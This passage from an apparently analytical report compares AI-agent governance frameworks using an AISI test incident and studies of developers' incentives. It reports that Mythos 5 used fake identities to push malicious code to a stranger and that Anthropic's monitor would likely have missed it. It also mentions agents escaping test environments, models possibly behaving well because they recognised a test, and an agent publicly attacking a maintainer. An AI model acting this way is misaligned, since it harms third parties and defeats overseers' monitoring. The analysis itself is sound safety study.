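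Mythos 5 was an extreme case, but six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where they said it would harm a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues then ran 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and each of the other six models in 8% or fewer. Astra's figure is harder to interpret because the model stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated.

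Anthropic's newer models rarely or never attacked. Anthropic suggests better training may have helped, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI's researchers cannot rule out from their experiments that these models instead held back because they recognised a test of alignment, which they did much more often than Mythos 5.

### The incident in each framework

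In most frameworks' terms, Anthropic was the model developer, AISI was both the deployer and the user, and the maintainer and GitHub, which hosts the project, were third parties. The next table applies each framework to the worst case. None of these documents discusses that case, so the entries are again this reference's own reading.

| Framework | Category that fits | Who would be responsible | Measure that might have helped |
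|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | A system reaches its goal by a method nobody specified | The people behind the system, at Anthropic and AISI | Simulations before wider use |
| Shavit and colleagues | Failure: the agent pursues its objective in a harmful way | Whoever departed from agreed good practice | Tight control of network access, with automatic monitoring |
| Gabriel and colleagues | The assistant's task comes before the interests of society | Mainly the developer | A rule that assistants always identify themselves as AI |
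| Anthropic | Conflict with human values and expectations | The developer for the model, the deployer for the environment | A sandbox that blocks network access by default |
| IMDA | Unauthorised action | The deployer | Human approval before the agent sends a message |
| Six security agencies | Behaviour risk, made worse by broad privileges | The organisation that runs the agent | Least privilege, and low-risk tasks only |
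| China's Opinions | Action without the user's authorisation | The Opinions leave this to other laws | A clear boundary around what the agent may decide alone |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk from a general-purpose model | The model developer | The developer's duty to assess and reduce such risks |

Every framework has a category for the incident, but often one that fits loosely. Nobody hijacked the agent and nobody at AISI meant to misuse it, so a security team that looked only for a human attacker would have found none. For the maintainer, it was an ordinary cyberattack except that the attacker was an AI agent. The frameworks cover the deception even less well, because most of their material on manipulation concerns an agent's own user, and here the agent tried to manipulate a stranger. The closest rule is that assistants should identify themselves as AI, which would forbid the fake identities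 but would have helped only if Mythos 5 had obeyed it.

Whether AISI or Anthropic is responsible depends on the framework. Under Singapore's framework or the joint security guidance, AISI would be responsible for most of the agent's behaviour because it connected the agent to the internet. AISI accepts that its design choices enabled the behaviour to some degree. Under the AI Act, responsibility falls on Anthropic instead, because a hacking exercise is not one of the Act's high-risk uses and only the rules for powerful models are relevant.

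The white paper's answer is the least certain. Shavit and colleagues would ask who had departed from good practice, but open internet access had been common in such tests. AISI could argue that it had met the standard of the time, and Anthropic could argue that no customer would have received the model without its filters. If the code had gone through and damaged somebody's computer, the victim might have found that both organisations had roughly followed normal practice.

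### Which measures would have worked

Limiting network access is the most convincing remedy. An agent that can reach only a short list of sites for downloading tools cannot open fake accounts, whatever it infers about the people involved. AISI is building finer network controls into its exercises and will require staff to justify internet access. It is also adding monitoring that can block an action during a test.

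Requiring approval before an agent contacts anyone would probably have worked too. The exercise did not require messages to strangers, so the first request would have looked odd to anyone who read it. The drawback is that someone must be available while agents work for days.

Measures that depend on the model's judgement look weaker. Anthropic trains Claude to stop and ask when it is unsure, but a model that has concluded its target is imaginary is no longer unsure, so it has no reason to ask. The same reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it. Järviniemi and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that its monitor would probably have missed a similar incident, because the model's explanation made its actions look legitimate. AISI was alerted by the traffic leaving its network, not by anything the agent had written.

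Chan and colleagues, IMDA and the AI Act all call for tests before wide use, but more testing would not have prevented the incident, which happened during a test. The more realistic a test is, the more damage an agent can do during it. The security agencies' advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks would have ruled out the exercise, but AISI would then not have learned what Mythos 5 would do.

People outside both organisations stopped the attack. The maintainer refused the code, and a suspicious member of the public opened it in an isolated environment. Most of the advice in these frameworks is for developers and deployers, and very little is for third parties. Shavit and colleagues' suggestions for airlines and banks and the Australian Signals Directorate's advice after the gym booking are partial exceptions. Volunteers who maintain open-source software would need advice they can follow without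 a security department.

### How far one case can go

This incident suits most of the frameworks because it consists of an agent taking a forbidden action. They would rank differently if a lonely user had come to rely on an assistant and its developer had then withdrawn it. The ethics study would have helped a lot with that case, and the joint security guidance not at all. Hindsight also makes the frameworks look more useful, because it is much easier to find a measure that would have stopped a known attack than to say which of a framework's dozens of measures an organisation would have put in place beforehand.

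One incident also cannot show how often such behaviour occurs, and AISI stresses that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models entered real systems without permission, all during exercises that the same outside partner had built and accidentally connected to the internet. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including records from training and many kinds of test, and found no further case as serious. Such behaviour therefore seems rare in that material, but an earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four cases, and the scan does not measure what happens when customers run their own agents.

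AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. At least one related case exists, though it involved no malicious code. Anthropic describes how a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected an OpenClaw agent's contribution. The agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to make him change his mind.

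## What incentives explain about the differences

A company that sells agents has more reason to write about prompt injection, which it can offer to prevent, than about accountants who may lose their jobs to its product. A ministry that wants businesses to adopt agents has a reason to present the risks as manageable. A framework's purpose predicts what it omits better than the type of organisation behind it does, but organisations choose what to write about and may choose subjects that suit them.

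### The argument from incentives

The argument has three premises:

1. An organisation gains or loses from what readers do after reading its framework. A customer may buy an agent, for example, or a legislator may drop a bill.
2. The organisation can choose which harms to include, because no law prescribes the list.
3. Its choices tend to favour its own interests. Nobody has to intend this. It is enough that managers fund some topics, lawyers strike out some sentences and staff learn which concerns get a hearing.

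If all three premises hold, a framework will stress harms its publisher benefits from preventing, and neglect harms that would make the publisher lose customers, money or authority if readers took them seriously.

| Group | What it gains from | What its frameworks should stress | What they should neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Sales, adoption and limited liability | Failures that a product feature or a careful customer can prevent | Job loss, dependence on the product, and the developer's own liability |
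| Governments that promote AI | Adoption | Risks that good management can control | Reasons not to use an agent at all |
| Security agencies | Fewer breaches, and a larger role in preventing them | Attacks and excessive access | Harms that involve no breach |
| Data protection authorities | Carrying out their statutory mandate | Unlawful use of personal data | Harms that involve no personal data |
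| Academics | Novelty and a reputation for independence | New, large-scale harms and the conduct of companies | Routine failures and how often they happen |

Several of these predictions hold. The security agencies omit job loss and emotional dependence. Chan and colleagues stress the power of large technology companies, and Raji and Bashir found little empirical work among academic papers. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which published the report by Hammond and colleagues on multi-agent risk, is a partner in a fund for research on that subject, so it benefits if others consider it important.

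Other predictions based on incentives fail. Google DeepMind's ethics study covers job loss and dependence at length. It also covers the harm of developers favouring paying partners over users, which Google itself could do. IMDA tells organisations that a fixed, rule-based process sometimes suits a task better than an agent does, although the Singapore government subsidises adoption.

### Audience, type of document, date and expertise

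Audience, document type, date and expertise could also explain the differences, even if no author is self-interested. Writers choose what their readers can use, and an engineer who sets an agent's permissions can act on advice about passwords but not on advice about unemployment. A web page listing five principles has less room than a book. Older documents can't describe attacks that nobody had thought of yet. People also write about what they know, so a security engineer will notice prompt injection regardless of employer.

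A security agency has a legal mandate for security, writes for security staff and employs security experts. Its incentives, audience and expertise would each lead it to write the same document, so we cannot tell from the document which of them shaped it. Better evidence comes from people who explain their own priorities, or from cases where one factor changes while another stays fixed.

### The reasons developers give

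For *The Perils of Agency*, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and IBM Research asked 35 IBM developers for their reasons. They came from different product teams, and all had worked on reducing an agent's risks. Customer support and information technology were the most common fields, with seven developers each. Before an interview of about an hour, each developer chose from a list the three principles that raised the most concern for their product. The list included privacy, fairness, accountability, and human, social and environmental wellbeing. The developers then rated how relevant a set of related risks was.

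The researchers identified ten risks in what the developers told them.

| Risk | Developers who raised it (of 35) |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate models, whose errors grow over a long task | 19 |
| Actions that nobody can explain or trace | 16 |
| Leaks of intellectual property or personal information | 14 |
| Attacks on, or damage to, connected tools and systems | 10 |
| Agents that break the rules their developers set | 8 |
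| Behaviour that developers cannot reproduce | 8 |
| Unclear accountability for an agent's actions | 8 |
| Errors that accumulate across models, tools and agents | 7 |
| Delays that accumulate in the same way | 4 |
| Unauthorised use of the agent | 3 |

These counts measure how many developers thought of a risk, not how often it occurs or how much damage it does. The third row also complicates the finding that privacy ranked low, because developers did worry about leaks, mostly from company repositories and customer data. Such leaks can lose them a client. They paid less attention to job loss and to privacy as a wider social concern. The researchers contrast this with a survey of around 10,000 people in ten countries, who put job availability and privacy among their main worries about AI.

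Each developer took five risks, drawn at random from those they had rated as relevant, ranked them by priority and explained the ranking. Fourteen developers gave priority to risks that would make the agent do its task badly, 13 to risks that would put off users, and 12 to severe failures after release. Eleven cited compliance with the law, and nine cited clients' concerns or current business goals. One developer gave a low priority to the risk that an agent exploits its users' trust, because the team would not get to it until much later. The developer did not deny that this harm mattered, but repeatedly postponing work on a harm protects users no more than denying it would.

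Developers also described what discouraged them from reducing a risk. Twenty-two mentioned the engineering work, and 15 said that another team was responsible for the component at fault or that the problem was outside their role. Twelve feared that safeguards would make the agent perform worse, ten mentioned competing business priorities, and nine mentioned a lack of time.

These answers are good evidence for the third premise, that interests shape attention even if nobody means to hide anything. They also support the explanation based on expertise. Nine developers said they relied on their own judgement because agents were too new for established practices or guidance to exist. One described the job as purely technical and left regulation to the rest of the company. The answers from the 11 who cited compliance with laws such as the GDPR and the EU AI Act show that legislators can raise the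 priority of a risk by making it expensive to ignore.

### Safety against usefulness

The interviews also included a bow-tie exercise, named after the shape of the diagram. The developer puts one risk in the centre, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, then adds controls on both sides. For the expenses agent, the risk might be a false claim. A misread receipt could cause it, and a second check of the amount could prevent it. If the claim went through anyway, the company would pay too much, unless the employee could withdraw it in time.

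Many of the controls that developers described made their agents less agentic. Fifteen developers limited an agent's freedom to adapt, such as by fixing its steps or the form of its answers. Eight restricted its tools, seven required a person to confirm or revise its actions, and five gave it easier goals. One team turned its agent into a predefined workflow. Companies add autonomy to make a product more valuable, but their developers then remove some of it for safety. One developer said that an agent loses value as its tools become more limited.

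Controls that leave an agent's abilities intact avoid this loss, but they may be unreliable. Fourteen developers had added automatic checks of the agent's work, many of which used another language model. Seventeen developers worried that controls were inconsistent, often because the checking model was as unpredictable as the agent.

A company that sells agents has a commercial reason to favor monitoring them over limiting them to narrower tasks. The six security agencies, which sell no agents, recommend using them only for low-risk tasks. This fits the incentive argument, though Anthropic and OpenAI have both built sandboxes that restrict their own agents.

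The study is limited to a single company. The researchers recruited people who already had experience with risk, so other developers may think about it less. The findings rest on what participants said about their work. Three of the researchers who coded the interviews worked for IBM at the time, although colleagues from outside the company helped develop the themes. The ranking exercise left out any risk a developer considered irrelevant, so it doesn't show how low that risk would have ranked.

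The most serious limit on applying this evidence to public frameworks is that these developers build products, and the people who write a company's public principles may have different priorities. Those writers may care more about society because that is their job, or more about the company's reputation. Also, none of the eight main documents comes from IBM.

### What companies disclose about their agents

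*The AI Agent Index*, published in February 2025, drew on public information about agents and correspondence with their developers. It found that developers generally gave ample information about what their agents could do but limited information about safety. Only about one system in five, for example, had a published safety policy.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 highly agentic and widely used products and records six categories of information about each: legal matters, technical capabilities, autonomy and control, interaction with other systems, evaluation, and safety. The researchers chose depth over breadth because the most widely deployed agents probably have the greatest effects. They also substantially revised the previous edition's inclusion criteria, so a change in disclosure rates could reflect the different set of products rather than a change in companies' openness.

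The gap between capability and safety reporting fits the incentive argument, because describing what an agent can do helps to sell it. But companies may also have less to report about safety. Ten of the IBM developers struggled to assess risks at all, for example because nobody could define a correct answer in their field. A company may also withhold some test results because they would help attackers.

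These excuses are more plausible for missing evaluations than for missing policies. Writing a safety policy requires no difficult test, and publishing one doesn't have to reveal any weakness. If four companies in five don't publish one, they probably see little benefit in doing so.

### Anthropic's principles and its securities filing

Anthropic has described the risks of its agents in documents with different legal consequences. No law prescribes the content of its five agent principles, but a company that offers shares to the public in the United States must file a document listing the risks to investors, who can sue if it leaves out an important one. The risk factors in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, run to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

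| Subject | Agent principles and advice to NIST | Securities filing |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss | Absent | Listed as a risk |
| Concentrated wealth and power | Absent | Listed, both within and between countries |
| Manipulation of people | Absent | AI could try to manipulate humans |
| Alignment | Anthropic cannot yet measure it reliably | Measurement may get worse as models conceal their objectives |
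| Who pays for an agent's mistakes | Not addressed | Anthropic may face large claims |
| Loss of skills through reliance on AI | Absent | Absent |

Anthropic was therefore aware of several harms that its principles omit, and it described them once leaving them out had become risky. This makes ignorance a less likely explanation for the omissions. Timing could account for part of the change, since Anthropic published the principles in August 2025 and its advice to NIST in March 2026, but job loss and concentrated power were already familiar subjects when the principles came out.

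The comparison does not prove that Anthropic left these harms out of its principles to protect sales, because the documents also have different readers. An investor may need to know that job losses could turn voters against AI companies, but someone setting up an agent can't use that information.

Audience is a worse explanation for the omission of who pays when an agent causes harm, since a business that lets an agent move money would want to know. In a draft of the filing, Anthropic told investors that the limits on liability in its contracts might not be "enforceable or adequate" for claims over what agents do, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. Anthropic also said it was unsettled whether an agent's action can legally bind the person or organisation that deployed it. Customers could reasonably expect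 to find their own liability covered in a contract instead of a list of principles, but this omission fits the incentive argument better than any of the others.

Almazora (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* that the public version of the filing lists the kinds of legal claim Anthropic expects, including negligence, product liability and failure to warn. How much Anthropic would owe may depend on whether courts treat an AI system as a product or a service.

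Securities law protects investors, so it does not correct every omission. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, points out that harms to other people appear in the filing as possible costs to Anthropic. The company mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions the loss of skills. A doctor who gets worse at a task after relying on an algorithm is harmed, but that harm is unlikely to reduce Anthropic's share price. Chakravorti proposes a second document on risks to the public, and has an interest in the idea, having created a register of such risks.

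Mills calls the filing unusually candid, while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that it plays down the danger, mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems as ordinary ones. They are using different standards. The warnings are extreme for a company selling shares, but mild compared with the views of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The threat of a lawsuit gives a company much more reason to list a danger than to estimate how likely it is.

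In a policy proposal, Anthropic asks for a law that would make developers of the most capable models test for four dangers (biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research), publish the results, and answer to an agency with power to act. A company that only wanted to avoid obligations would not ask for this. A sceptic could answer that the law would also impose costs on Anthropic's competitors, and that the four dangers do not include job loss or dependence. Even so, Anthropic has stressed different harms when addressing customers, investors and legislators, and what it sells cannot by itself explain those differences.

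The same is true of Google, whose ethics researchers and security engineers define alignment differently.

### The same author and the same government

A good test of an employer's influence would be to compare frameworks that one author wrote at a university and later at an AI company. Iason Gabriel's work offers a partial substitute. Gabriel had the same employer but different co-authors and publishers for the ethics study, the scales for measuring agents and the report on multi-agent risk. The harms described in each document varied with its subject.

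Alan Chan's work shows a similar pattern, although Chan did not work for a developer. The 2023 paper that Chan led emphasises concentrated power, while the multi-agent report that Chan later co-wrote covers only risks from interactions between agents. That narrower scope doesn't show that Chan had stopped worrying about powerful companies. Both cases are weak evidence that a document's subject explains which risks it covers better than its writers' employers do, since large groups wrote these documents and an employer can influence which subjects its staff take on.

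Singapore's government both promotes agents and uses them. IMDA, which advises businesses, and GovTech, which has to deal with the consequences when its own agents fail, both favour a gradual start with limited access. If promoting agents made the government play down their risks, IMDA's advice should be laxer than GovTech's practice. However, the two are similar partly because IMDA borrowed from GovTech.

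The two versions of IMDA's framework provide a better test, because companies commented on the first. The second version is more demanding of organisations, whereas we would expect it to be less demanding if the companies had used their comments to weaken the advice. Both versions give little advice to the companies that train models. Some of those companies commented, but their comments cannot have caused this, because they came after the first version.

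China's authorities, which also promote agents, told state bodies not to install OpenClaw on office devices but advised everyone else on how to run it more safely. This fits the incentive argument, since a government may well be more careful when it bears the loss itself. But government offices also hold more sensitive files than most households, which would justify a stricter rule even for a government with no interest in promoting AI.

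### Companies that publish their own failures

Some companies publish their failures, although the incentive argument seems to predict that they will hide them. Anthropic revealed how rarely users refused Claude Code's requests, and that its monitor would probably have missed an incident like the one at AISI. In February 2026 it reported that two of its models had sometimes knowingly given small amounts of help towards chemical weapons when operating a computer, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). OpenAI has published accounts of how its agents escaped from their test environments.

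Defenders of the incentive argument can reply that candour is good for business. Anthropic attracts business customers by emphasising safety, as Ortutay (2026) observes in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, and the danger of AI is in some ways part of its sales pitch. This may be true, but if both silence and candour help sales, the incentive argument fits any publication and no longer predicts anything.

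The argument can be tested only if it is clear beforehand which disclosures would be against a company's interest. Two conditions seem reasonable: the company could have kept the fact secret, and the fact is useful to somebody who might sue, regulate or leave the company. OpenAI's account of the July breach fails the first condition, because Hugging Face was also a victim and could have made the breach public. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) meets the second only in part. Its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was very low is reassuring for customers, but Anthropic also published an outside review by METR, whose conclusions it could not be sure of controlling.

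The report about chemical weapons meets both conditions, because it came from Anthropic's own evaluations and a regulator or a claimant could use it. Anthropic recognises the danger of such candour, warning investors that its public statements about risk "may be used against us in litigation". In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission demanded information from the company about the safety and security of its products, according to Almazora.

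Anthropic also told investors that it had delayed training its next base model for more than a month. It spent the time strengthening its defences against the theft of its models and other intellectual property. Those defences protect Anthropic's most valuable assets as well as protecting the public from thieves who might misuse a model, so the delay is not clear evidence that the company sacrificed revenue for safety.

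Companies have published some of their own failures, so they do not hide everything that could hurt them. They may still disclose more about failures that a better product can fix, such as faulty approval prompts and vulnerable models, than about problems it cannot fix, such as job losses.

### Documented and inferred motives

It is much harder to show that an organisation's interest caused an omission than to show that the interest exists. Singapore's ministry says it wants to leave room for innovation, and China's State Council has set a target for adoption. Anthropic's legal form requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated public purpose. It has also acknowledged to investors that its success depends on building leading models, and that the models' abilities may advance faster than its safety measures. In these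 documents, none of the three organisations gives an interest as its reason for leaving out a harm.

The IBM interviews come closest to documenting a motive, because developers explained why they prioritized some risks over others, but this evidence covers only product decisions.

According to the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the research group, argues that Anthropic has focused on future catastrophes at the expense of present harms such as ordinary chatbot errors, and that it used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. Anthropic's policy proposal emphasizes catastrophe, which supports her first claim, and the company's appeal to safety-minded customers is well documented. But the claim that its concern was only a veneer is an inference about motive, and Anthropic's disclosures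 that went against its own interests count against it.

Incentives may not explain what academics and officials write, either. A researcher may write about a new harm because journals reward novelty, or because the harm is serious and nobody else has noticed it. A security agency may want a bigger budget, but its long experience with attacks is enough to explain why it writes about them.

On this evidence, incentives explain much of how companies rank the risks of their products, why they disclose more about capability than safety, and why they leave open who pays for an agent's mistakes. Incentives explain much less about which harms a public framework covers. Its audience and subject usually predict that as well or better, and Google and Anthropic have both written at length about harms that could damage their business. Before that, incentives may affect which frameworks an organisation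 decides to write. Early drafts with comments from lawyers and sales staff would be the best evidence of whether anyone removed a harm to protect the business.
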